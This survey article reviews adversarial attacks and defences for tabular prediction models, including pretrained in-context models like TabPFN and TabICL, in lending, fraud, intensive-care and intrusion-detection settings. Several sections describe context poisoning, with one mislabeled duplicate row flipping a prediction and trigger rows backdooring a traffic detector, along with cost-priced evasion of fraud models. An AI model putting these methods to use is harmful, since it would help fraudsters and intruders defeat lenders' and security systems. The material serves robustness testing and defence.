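A tabular foundation model takes as input a new row and a context, which is a set of rows with known labels. For example, a lender could supply 10,000 past loans with their outcomes and get a prediction for a new applicant in a single pass through the network.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce these predictions. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote in which every context row has a weight, the weights sum to 1, and the class with the largest total weight wins. Suppose four past borrowers get weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.15 for the loan applicant, and only the first two repaid. "Repaid" gets 0.6 of the vote, so she gets the loan. Changing the second borrower's label to "defaulted" lowers that share to 0.4, and she is refused although her own row is unchanged.

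TabICLv2 behaves approximately as if it averaged its internal representations of the rows in each class and chose the class with the nearest average. Over 49 data sets, this rule was 85.4% accurate and TabICLv2 itself 86.4%. TabPFNv2 behaves approximately like a weighted vote, whose probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When Biloš and colleagues made the weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always predicting the most common class.

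A tester can therefore change the new row, the context, or the whole table at once. An ordinary network also depends on labelled rows, but changing those rows has no effect until someone retrains it. Alparslan (2026) argues in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* that the two vulnerabilities differ only in timing, because a changed context row affects the next prediction.

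### Why gradients fail on trees

A decision tree sends a row through a series of comparisons, such as "debt ratio < 0.3", until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. As *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains, a boosted ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees and converts the sum to a probability. A tiny ensemble for the loan applicant could have two trees:

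- Tree 1 gives +1 if the debt ratio x2 is below 0.3, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +0.5 if income x1 is above 0.4, and −0.5 otherwise.

Her score is 1.5 at (0.6, 0.2). It is still 1.5 at a debt ratio of 0.299, and it drops to −0.5 at 0.3. The score jumps at thresholds and its slope is zero everywhere between them, so PGD would never move from her row, although her flip distance is only 0.1.

The same structure makes an exact search possible. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses a mixed-integer program with a 0-or-1 variable for each comparison. The program activates exactly one leaf per tree and keeps comparisons on the same feature consistent. For example, a debt ratio below 0.3 must also be below 0.5. The solver then finds the smallest change that flips the decision, measured in the L0, L1, L2 or L∞ norm. The problem is NP-complete,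 so some ensembles could take impractically long, but the paper reports acceptable running times for common ones.

Kantchelian and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests were easier to fool than the neural network and linear models they tested. Adding over 11 million altered examples during boosting produced the most robust model in the comparison without lowering its accuracy. Digits consist of hundreds of similar pixels, so this ranking may not hold for tables. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) instead build each tree to minimise the loss under attack, and report ensembles that are accurate and nearly insensitive to attacks on three public data sets.

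### Nine models under one attack

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues compared all three kinds of model in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They used CAA with a budget of 0.5 on three TabularBench data sets. The other two have more than the 500 features that the foundation models accept. The attacker could see the weights and the context but change only the test row. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack on the positive class (unpaid loans, phishing addresses and patients who died):

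| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% / 52.6% | 93.3% / 56.9% | 77.6% / 63.6% |
| Random forest | 64.6% / 27.5% | 95.9% / 48.3% | 49.3% / 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% / 10.3% | 97.4% / 16.3% | 80.4% / 35.7% |
| TabICL | 59.6% / 10.2% | 96.7% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 30.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 25.2% | 70.7% / 30.8% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% / 5.6% | 93.6% / 8.3% | 75.5% / 46.0% |
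| VIME | 67.1% / 2.8% | 92.5% / 47.1% | 72.3% / 50.3% |
| TabNet | 67.5% / 0.3% | 93.4% / 9.1% | 79.7% / 5.5% |
| RLN | 68.1% / 0.0% | 94.4% / 10.6% | 77.5% / 60.9% |

STG is the most robust model on all three data sets, but the ranking of the other models varies. RLN is last on the loan data and second on the intensive care data. The random forest drops from second to eighth on the intensive care data, partly because it predicts only 49.3% of the deaths even without an attack.

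The paper's conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones holds consistently only in comparison with STG. Both foundation models beat four of the five specialised networks on the loans and three on phishing, but only TabNet on intensive care.

Some of the differences come from the models' different thresholds. Before the attack, TabPFNv2 catches fewer unpaid loans than XGBoost, but it also rejects fewer good ones, and its overall accuracy is higher (68.1% against 64.7%). On intensive care, 44% of the deaths that each model predicted correctly stayed correct under attack, even though XGBoost seems more robust than TabPFNv2, at 35.7% against 30.8%.

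The choice of attack also has a large effect. TabICL scored 82.9% on phishing under CAPGD, the gradient stage of CAA, which was the best score of the seven models CAPGD can attack. The full attack cut this to 20.2%, fourth among the seven.

### Budget and search length

Djilani and colleagues repeated the attack on TabPFNv2 and TabICL with budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Robust accuracy fell slightly between 0.25 and 0.5, then stayed flat up to 1, except on the intensive care data, where it kept falling. The budget had a drastic effect on the robust accuracy of the networks trained on one table.

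Lengthening the genetic search, MOEVA, from 50 to 200 generations at a budget of 0.5 more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models on the phishing data. It also lowered their robust accuracy on the intensive care data, but made no meaningful difference on the loan data. Doubling or halving the number of gradient steps had much less effect.

The flips that the longer search found were within the original budget, so the shorter search overstated robustness. This also casts doubt on the flat budget curve, because a larger budget gives the search more rows to explore, and it may not find the additional flips in the same number of generations. The phishing scores in the table come from 100 generations, so they are probably too high. A longer search changed nothing on the loans, so there is less reason to doubt those scores.

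Search length affected XGBoost and the random forest too. CAA's gradient stage cannot run on trees, so they are attacked only with the genetic search, and their scores may overstate their robustness relative to the networks.

A tester should keep extending the search until the score stops falling, but this is slow for foundation models. A full attack on one took about an hour on a graphics processor, with MOEVA accounting for over 90% of the computation. Attacking the other models took negligible time.

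### Replaying altered rows on other models

In the transfer tests, Djilani and colleagues took the rows that CAA had altered to fool one model and ran them on the others. Some of these rows worked better than a direct attack. The table shows robust accuracy on the loans (direct scores differ slightly between the paper's tables):

| Model tested | Direct attack | Rows altered to fool VIME |
|---|---|---|
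| STG | 52.6% | 62.1% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| TabICL | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.2% | 9.9% |

If the replayed rows obey the same rules and budget, as CAA's successful rows should, the random forest's true robust accuracy is at most 6.5%. It ranked second on the loans because the search was weak. This suggests that tests of tree ensembles could be improved with little extra effort by attacking a neural network first and replaying the altered rows on the trees.

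An attacker can also use a foundation model as the source of a transfer attack, which requires some context rows but no training. On the intensive care data, rows altered to fool TabICL cut the random forest's accuracy from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. On the loan data, such rows cut STG's accuracy only from 66.0% to 65.0%.

An attacker who has the same pretrained model may still not know the context. On the loans, attacking a copy of TabPFNv2 gave these results:

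| Context available to the attacker | TabPFNv2 on the loans | TabPFNv2 on intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context | 9.2% | 30.8% |
| 10,000 other rows from the same training data | 32.6% | 35.4% |
| A tenth of the exact context | 46.0% | 36.9% |

The weights are identical in every case, so the context alone causes the differences. Keeping the context secret would protect a lender somewhat but would do little for the hospital.

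### Hardening the context

The context also offers a way to defend the model. Djilani and colleagues split it into five parts and attack the rows of each part in turn, with the other four parts as context. The altered rows then replace the originals but keep their correct labels. The procedure repeats this for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original rows so that no row moves further than 0.3. The network's weights do not change. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the weights on altered rows:

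| Model | Data | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Altered context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | Phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | Intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | Loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| TabICL | Phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| TabICL | Intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

(The paper's introduction describes a gain on the loans from 9.9% to 41.2%, but 9.9% appears to be a starting score for TabICL and 41.2% the final score for TabPFNv2.)

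These gains do not come from flagging nearly everyone, which inflated some scores in TabularBench. TabPFNv2's overall accuracy on the loans fell from 68.1% to 67.5%, and the share of unpaid loans it caught barely changed. However, the phishing scores may again be too high, since a longer search could find more flips. The adversarially trained versions of TabTransformer and RLN also remain well ahead on the loans.

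The defence works much less well if the altered context rows come from the gradient attack alone. With those rows, TabPFNv2 scored 94.7% on phishing under the gradient attack but 25.9% under CAA, which is about its CAA score with no defence.

### Random faults and distorted tables

Other studies damage the context rather than the test row. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi gave TabPFN synthetic two-class tables in which only two columns carried original information about the label. With six irrelevant columns and 1,500 context rows, its ROC-AUC was 0.974. They then widened the table to 512 columns and replaced up to 128 of the irrelevant columns with non-linear transformations of the two useful ones. In a separate test with 6,000 rows, they flipped up to 35% of the labels at random. ROC-AUC stayed high in all these tests.

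A simple vote shows why random errors in labels can do so little harm. Suppose 100 equally weighted context rows decide the loan applicant's case, and all of them are labelled "repaid". If each label has a 35% chance of being wrong, wrong labels will outnumber correct ones less than one time in a thousand. Somebody who could choose which labels to change would need only 51, or less than 1% of a context of 6,000 rows. (TabPFN's real weights are far less even.)

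Hu and Ghelichi's results are encouraging for a lender with messy records, but they come from synthetic tables, like most of those used in pretraining. ROC-AUC can also stay high even when individual decisions change.

Biloš and colleagues used mostly real data and designed changes to exploit the way the models classify. They tested these on 24 data sets and included Mitra, another pretrained model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, from a starting level of about 88%:

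| Change | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the table with noise | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Flip the labels of the most central context rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Replace values by their rank in the column | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| Reweight high- and low-variance directions | −8.3 | −5.0 | −8.9 |

Ranking keeps the order of the values but discards the distances between them. Ranking barely affects Mitra because the model first converts features to quantiles. The results behind the averages differ greatly between data sets, and the 95% interval for TabPFNv2 under ranking runs from −15.1 to −2.4.

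Biloš and colleagues also trained ordinary models on the same corrupted data to see how much of the damage was specific to pretrained models. Reweighting hurt an ordinary feed-forward network at least as much, so those drops are not specific to foundation models. In a broader test on 49 data sets, TabPFN reached 82.8% after the label flips and XGBoost reached 78.2%. After ranking, TabPFN reached 75.6% and XGBoost reached 73.7%.

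The last figure is puzzling because trees only compare values with thresholds, so XGBoost should be unaffected if the same ranking applies to the training and test rows. Its low score suggests that the two sets were transformed differently, in which case part of the drop comes from the mismatch.

### Chosen changes to the context

Alparslan tested how few context rows must be changed to flip the prediction for a single target row. He replaced one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target row, labelled with the wrong class. The tests covered 1,480 target rows from 30 data sets, with contexts of up to 2,400 rows.

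A single copy with the wrong label flipped an average of 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the true label flipped almost none, so the wrong label caused the flips. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so a lender who monitored only overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

The result for TabICLv2 is surprising under the nearest-average rule, since one row among a thousand barely moves a class average. Alparslan found that the target row's representation moves instead, towards the average of the wrong class. In TabPFN-3.5, the copy also increases the weight on genuine rows of the wrong class.

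Models trained on the same poisoned rows were not necessarily safer. The random forest's predictions flipped almost every time, and CatBoost's flipped about as often as the foundation models' did. Only logistic regression's predictions mostly stayed the same. Whether the flips are model errors is also debatable. If a past borrower with exactly the same figures as an applicant defaulted, a lender might well want that to count against the applicant. Alparslan describes the models as reasoning soundly from forged evidence, and recommends controlling who can write to the context and checking it for duplicates of the row under review.

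Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared several ways of manipulating a context on two sets of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Each context had 2,000 rows. On CIC-IDS2017, they found:

| Change to the context | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious rows relabelled as benign, 5% | 99.9% accurate | 99.1% accurate |
| Malicious rows relabelled as benign, 20% | 98.9% accurate | 88.2% accurate |
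| Genuine rows near the other class selected, 20% | 99.6% accurate | 99.7% accurate |
| Ten rows with a trigger and the label "benign" | 95.9% of marked attacks pass | 99.7% of marked attacks pass |

The trigger sets a few features to 10 standard deviations above the mean. The attacker then puts the same values in a malicious row, and the model classifies the row as benign. The model still classifies rows without the trigger almost perfectly. A check for outliers should catch a trigger this extreme.

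XGBoost missed no marked attacks, but Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean rows. The comparison therefore shows that the poisoned context caused the effect, but not that XGBoost would resist poisoned training data. Genuine rows did no harm, but the test covered only one way of selecting them, on data where all the models were already over 99% accurate.

### Stable under noise, fragile under attack

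Hu and Ghelichi call TabPFN highly robust, while Djilani and colleagues cut its accuracy on the loans to 9.0%. The findings are compatible because the tests differ. Hu and Ghelichi put random faults in the context and measure average performance on ordinary test rows. Djilani and colleagues leave the context clean and search for the worst feasible change to each test row.

Nassiri and colleagues make a more direct comparison by adding both random noise and an attack to test rows, with the same L∞ budget in standard deviations. The attack follows gradients on a substitute network trained to imitate the target model, so it also works against XGBoost. The table gives the share of predictions flipped by the attack minus the share flipped by noise, at selected budgets:

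| Data | Model | Budget | Attack minus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.20 | 38.0 points |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.30 | 38.5 points |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 0.05 | 35.1 points |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 0.50 | 0.6 points |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.30 | 54.3 points |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 0.10 | 52.0 points |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.50 | 51.4 points |

In most of these rows, the direction of the change matters far more than its size, for both trees and pretrained networks. The rows for TabPFN-2.5 and XGBoost show each model's largest gap across budgets. A stronger attack might widen the gaps, and enforcing domain constraints, which this test doesn't do, might narrow them.

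TabICL on CIC-IDS2017 is the exception. At a budget of 0.50, noise flips its predictions almost as often as the attack does, so it is fragile under both. Half a standard deviation in each of 75 features is a lot of noise. Without the noise test, though, the attack's high success rate would have looked like evidence of an effective search.

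## Credit, fraud, medical and security systems

Benchmarks compare many models on a few tables, while case studies examine one application in detail. In most case studies, researchers train their own model on public data and attack it offline. A few test a model or data set that belongs to a bank or payment company. Very few observe how people alter their data in the field or how often real records are wrong. The two field studies described below did not involve neural networks.

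### Peer-to-peer loans

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used 396,030 loans from the Lending Club, a platform that matched borrowers with private lenders. It tested logistic regression, a transformer, and a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 150 units.

The attacks could change only what an applicant might plausibly misstate, which included income, debt ratio, revolving credit balance, the share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and zip code. The last two are categories, which the gradient attacks had to keep valid, so those attacks presumably altered only the four numbers. FGSM and PGD could move each number by a tenth of its range. The size of that change in dollars is unclear for income, because incomes in the raw data run up to $8.7 million and the paper removes implausible values without giving the cut-off.

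The gradient attacks altered only the loans that went unpaid, to make them look safe. PGD lowered the feed-forward network's ROC-AUC from 0.901 to 0.872. Attacks had much larger effects in other tests on Lending Club data, where the genetic search MOEVA flipped the model's decision on 97.5% of loans and CAA reduced one network's accuracy on unpaid loans to zero.

### Why the credit results differ so much

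Part of the difference comes from the metric. ROC-AUC depends only on whether unpaid loans get higher risk scores than repaid ones. If a lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.5, a future defaulter who lowers her score from 0.7 to 0.49 gets the loan. She still ranks above a good borrower at 0.2, so the ROC-AUC barely changes.

DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so it tends to lower recall more than ROC-AUC. It lowered the transformer's ROC-AUC only from 0.905 to 0.856, but the share of unpaid loans the transformer caught fell from 75.9% to 50.5%, which would matter much more to a lender.

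The metric can't explain everything, though. TabularBench also measures the share of unpaid loans caught, and the gap is still huge:

| | Peer-to-peer study, feed-forward network | TabularBench, RLN |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid loans caught, before → after attack | 77.3% → 69.7% | 68.3% → 0.0% |
| Budget | 0.1 for each feature (L∞) | 0.5 in total (L2) |
| Search | 40 gradient steps | gradient steps, then genetic search |
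| ROC-AUC before the attack | 0.90 | about 0.71 |

If four features each move by 0.1, the L2 distance is 0.2, less than half of TabularBench's budget. The search was also weaker. Gradient attacks alone missed many flips in the CAA experiments, so a genetic search might flip some of the 69.7%.

Limiting the attack to a few features made it much weaker. When Niewzwaag and colleagues let PGD change every feature in a preliminary test, ROC-AUC fell to 0.74 at the same budget of 0.1, to 0.36 at 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.4. At 0.4, the model rated almost every defaulter as safer than almost every good borrower.

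The data may matter most. A ROC-AUC of 0.90 is suspiciously high for Lending Club loans, since none of the five TabularBench architectures came close to it. One column, plausibly the zip code, may nearly reveal the outcome. Random corruption, which could swap zip codes, lowered the feed-forward network's ROC-AUC to 0.855, a larger drop than PGD caused. If the network relies on a column that PGD cannot change, its robustness would disappear without that column.

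A replication on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, fits this explanation. The feed-forward network had a ROC-AUC of only 0.698 before any attack. PGD lowered it to 0.587 and DeepFool to 0.545, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Random corruption, which could swap the applicant's state instead of the zip code, lowered it only to 0.690. PGD removed over half of the network's advantage over guessing on Prosper, compared with about 7% on the Lending Club data. The Prosper data are much smaller, with about 3,900 loans in each test set, so the exact figures are less certain.

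### Adversarial training on loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues then retrained the models on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered rows. These are the results for the feed-forward network:

| Training | Unpaid loans caught: unaltered | Altered by PGD | Altered by DeepFool | Good loans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| With PGD | 71.3% | 88.8% | 68.8% | 86.5% |
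| With DeepFool | 78.7% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| With a mixture of attacks | 71.9% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 86.2% |

The large apparent gain from training with PGD (88.8%) is misleading. A future defaulter who used PGD would be caught more often than one who told the truth (71.3%), so an attacker would have no reason to use it. The paper attributes this to PGD shifting features by a fixed amount, which the retrained network learns to recognise. Because the test altered only unpaid loans, recognising an altered row was enough to identify a defaulter. In practice, good borrowers who exaggerate their income might look the same and lose their loans.

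Training with DeepFool looks like a real improvement over ordinary training. Its lowest score in the table is 76.4%, against 69.7%, though it also led the network to reject slightly more good borrowers. In a second set of runs, the lowest scores were 74.3% with DeepFool and 64.4% with ordinary training, and the DeepFool-trained network accepted slightly more good loans. DeepFool training seems the better choice for this network, although the paper recommends training on a mixture of attacks because that gives the most balanced results.

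### What a fraudster can earn

Kireev and colleagues measured attacks in dollars on IEEE-CIS, a fraud dataset of about 600,000 payments. They used the same prices as in the search tests, 30 cents for a new device and email domain together and $20 for a new card. Attacks could flip TabNet's prediction on close to 100% of the test rows, and a successful attack earned an average of $125.

The flip rate is more informative than the profit. All three changes together cost $20.30, and the paper counts the full payment as the attacker's gain, so the $125 profit mostly reflects the size of the payments. The same applies to the home loan tests, where the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. The paper counts the whole loan as gain, which assumes that the attacker repays none of it.

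Many of the fraud attacks were extremely cheap. With a budget of $10, which rules out a new card, Universal Greedy flipped 45.3% of rows on average across TabNet, XGBoost and logistic regression. These attacks cost at most 30 cents each. A budget of $30, enough for all three changes, raised the share to 56.6%. (The paper also gives 68.2% for an unlimited budget, which is hard to explain when $30 already pays for everything.)

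Attacks on logistic regression had a success rate at least 50 percentage points lower than attacks on TabNet. But logistic regression classified only 62% of payments correctly, compared with about 77% for TabNet and 83% for XGBoost.

Always guessing the same class gives 50% accuracy on this test set, so about half its payments must be fraudulent. Fraud is far rarer among real payments. A bank would normally set its threshold to keep false alarms low, and the share of fraud that goes undetected could then be quite different.

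For the home loans, Kireev and colleagues estimated prices for many more changes. Applying on another weekday or at another hour costs 10 cents, a SIM card $10, a temporary transfer of a car's ownership $100, and a fake diploma $1,000. To improve a credit score, the attacker pays somebody with a perfect score to share an account. Each round costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the top, so moving from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as moving from 0.9 to 0.95. Some prices come from darknet markets, but others are only illustrative.

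### Defences based on cost and profit

The simplest defence is to hide every feature the attacker can change. This makes the model immune to the assumed attacks, so Kireev and colleagues use it as a baseline that any other defence has to beat on accuracy:

| Data | Accuracy with all features | With changeable features hidden | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts (bot or human) | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
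| Payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Hiding the features that can change removes almost none of the model's advantage over guessing for the Twitter accounts, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated there. It removes about a quarter of that advantage for the payments and more than two thirds for the home loans, where 28 of the 33 features can change.

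The cost-based defence is adversarial training in which the attacker's budget is set in dollars. Universal Greedy is too slow for this because it needs thousands of model evaluations per attack, so the defence uses a version of PGD that treats categories as continuous. A full change of category costs as much as the cheapest real change of that feature, and a partial change costs proportionally less.

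A possible flaw in this shortcut is that the formulas put no upper limit on the encoded values. When switching devices costs 10 cents, a $10 budget lets PGD move the device columns 100 times as far as a real switch would. Training on such rows could teach the network to ignore the device, which is close to hiding the feature.

The utility-based defence gives each row its own budget, equal to the attacker's gain minus the profit τ that makes an attack worthwhile. With τ = $50, it doesn't protect a $40 payment, but it protects a $60 payment against attacks that cost up to $10 and a $200 payment against attacks that cost up to $150. Making every possible change to a payment costs only $20.30 in total, so the defence fully protects payments above about $70 and doesn't protect those below $50.

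Both defences worked on the payments when the defender had assumed the right kind of attacker. After cost-based training, attacks made substantial profits only if they cost more than the defender had planned for. After utility-based training, attacks succeeded only for attackers willing to accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed.

The two training methods differed when the assumption was wrong. Cost-based training barely helped against profit-seeking attackers on the home loans, and with one budget ($4,000) it increased their profits. It did help on the payments, but training with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that hiding the three features was better. Utility-based training improved resistance to both kinds of attacker on both data sets. On the home loans, even the loosest version, which ignored attacks worth less than $1 million, cut the attack success rate by 40%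 without lowering accuracy.

Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-based training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. This seems reasonable, but the result depends on knowing the attacker's gain. In a further test where the attacker could also raise the payment amount, both defences still improved robustness, but a stricter profit limit in utility-based training no longer reliably reduced successful attacks. They acknowledge that the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains, and that nobody has worked out what happens when those estimates are wrong.

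### Bots, network traffic and patient records

The Twitter tests show how much the attacker's motive can matter. With a budget of $1,000, Universal Greedy disguised 80.2% of the accounts it attacked. When the cost could not exceed the gain, the rate dropped to 21.6%. The paper measures the gain from an account by its number of followers, so the second figure depends on the assumption that a follower is worth a dollar.

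In network security, the AURORA case study by Silva and colleagues included attacks designed to make malicious traffic look benign. The CatBoost detector was 99.74% accurate on ordinary data. The A2PM attack changed its classification to benign for 84.5% of the 737 records in the test sample that it had not already labelled benign, in less than a fifth of a second. HopSkipJump, with its encodings repaired afterwards, succeeded on 48.3%.

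These figures probably overstate what an intruder could do. The detector used only four features: the protocol, the state of the connection, the number of bytes sent and the longest gap between packets. A2PM could change all four, but the state of a connection depends partly on how the other computer responds, and an attack that needs one protocol may not work over another. AURORA did not check whether the altered traffic would still do harm.

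The detector also uses only four features. Silva and colleagues reduced the table to save computation, and removed the most important feature because it would have made the detector less reliable on unfamiliar computers. More features might make a detector harder to fool, because an intruder would have to keep them all consistent, or easier, because the intruder would have more features to change.

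There is less evidence on medical systems. The main figures for neural networks on patient records come from the intensive care data in TabularBench, where TabNet lost nearly all its accuracy under attack and STG lost far less. It is unclear who would carry out such an attack. A patient gains nothing by appearing less likely to die, although a hospital paid by diagnosis might have reason to alter a billing code. For a model that predicts deaths, missing measurements and typing errors are more realistic threats.

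A worst-case search can be useful even when there is no attacker. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used one to find the measurements in hospital records to which a network's predictions were most sensitive, so that staff could take extra care with them. The network took sequences of measurements over time as input, not single rows, but the same approach would work for an ordinary table.

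### Tests of institutions' own systems

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that a major bank used to decide on overdrafts. Existing attacks produced many altered applications that changed the decision, but all of them broke the bank's rules. The researchers then built a genetic search for applications that were valid, changed the decision and obtained a large overdraft, and it found thousands of valid attacks.

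Retraining the system on these examples made the same attack fail, though a different or longer search might still succeed. The study's main strength is that the rules came from a real bank.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted image attacks to fraud detection, where fraudulent rows are rare. They report a perfect success rate in their experiments and also tried the attacks on a fraud detection system in production. However, Kireev and colleagues point out that the method favours changes to less important features and cannot guarantee that the altered rows are feasible. A fraudster may therefore be unable to carry out some of the successful attacks.

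The most detailed study of this kind comes from Feedzai, a fraud detection software company. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) started with about 180 million card transactions from a payment network, of which 0.29% were fraudulent. They kept the 34 million made without the physical card, where the fraud rate was 1.2%. Their model was LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, so the results don't show how a neural network would perform, although the problem they address would affect one in the same way.

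A fraudster controls raw data such as the amount, the time and the card. The model also uses about 250 features computed from those data, such as the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. An attack that changed this count directly from 5 to 12 would contradict the card's payment history. To raise the count to 12, the fraudster would have to move several other payments into the same 24 hours, which would change those payments' features too.

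Melo and colleagues therefore alter the raw data and work out how the computed features change. Some updates are exact. If a card's payments over the past hour add up to $1,200 and the fraudster lowers the current one from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150. The effect of changing a payment's time is harder to calculate, because different payments then fall within each time window. Recomputing every window would be too slow during training, so they estimate the new values with lookup tables and regression models, and drop the features they can't estimate well this way. A flipped prediction that depends on such an estimate remains uncertain until somebody recomputes the real features.

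They asked fraud experts how difficult each change would be and turned the answers into costs:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, same type of card | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

A random search with 500 attempts per payment succeeded on 20% to 80% of payments, depending on the cost limit. Changing the card was especially effective because it resets the count of recent payments to 1 and changes the other features computed from the card's history. A test that allowed only small changes to the model's inputs would exclude this attack, even though a fraudster with several stolen cards could easily carry it out.

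Adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% in performance under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing. Performance here means the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, which suits a company that can investigate only a few alerts. Adversarial training reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

A model trained with a cost limit of 30, which excludes new cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained with higher limits. A company therefore has to decide which attacks it expects, much as in the tests by Kireev and colleagues.

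### Evidence from the field

All these attacks rely on assumptions about what people would change and what it would cost them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured both in a field experiment in Kenya, where some lenders use data from applicants' phones to decide on loans. The researchers gave participants an app that recorded their phone use and paid them according to what it recorded, so they had a reason to change their behaviour.

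The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each kind of behaviour was to change, then built scoring rules that took these estimates into account. When participants knew how the rules worked, these rules performed better than rules fitted in the usual way. The rules were linear formulas, not neural networks, and the participants were earning rewards, not applying for real loans. Still, the experiment measured a difficulty that offline studies have to guess, and a lender could use such measurements as the cost function in an attack on its own network.

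The best evidence on honest mistakes is a US Federal Trade Commission study of credit reports, the *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2012). The FTC asked 1,001 consumers to check their reports from the three main credit bureaus and dispute any errors that might matter. About one in five got at least one report corrected. The corrections changed the credit scores of 13% of all participants and moved about 5% into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

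This is close to a flip probability measured on real errors, but it applies to conventional credit scores, and a neural network given the same reports might react more or less strongly. The study probably missed most errors that helped consumers, because people have little reason to dispute them. Its findings suggest that a noise test on credit data should leave many reports unchanged and add large errors to a few, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else.

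### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use, as Niewzwaag and colleagues note. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies and resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate their results, including through inputs designed to make a model err. Noise tests help assess resilience to errors, and adversarial attacks help assess resistance to manipulation, so a lender would need both.

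These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports an amendment that postpones the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk category, so most of the fraud detectors described above would not have to meet Article 15.

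The article sets no budget, distance or minimum robust accuracy. A lender could report that its network's ROC-AUC falls only from 0.90 to 0.87 under attack. A regulator would then need to ask which features the attack could change, how far it could change them, and how many loans it got approved that were then not repaid.
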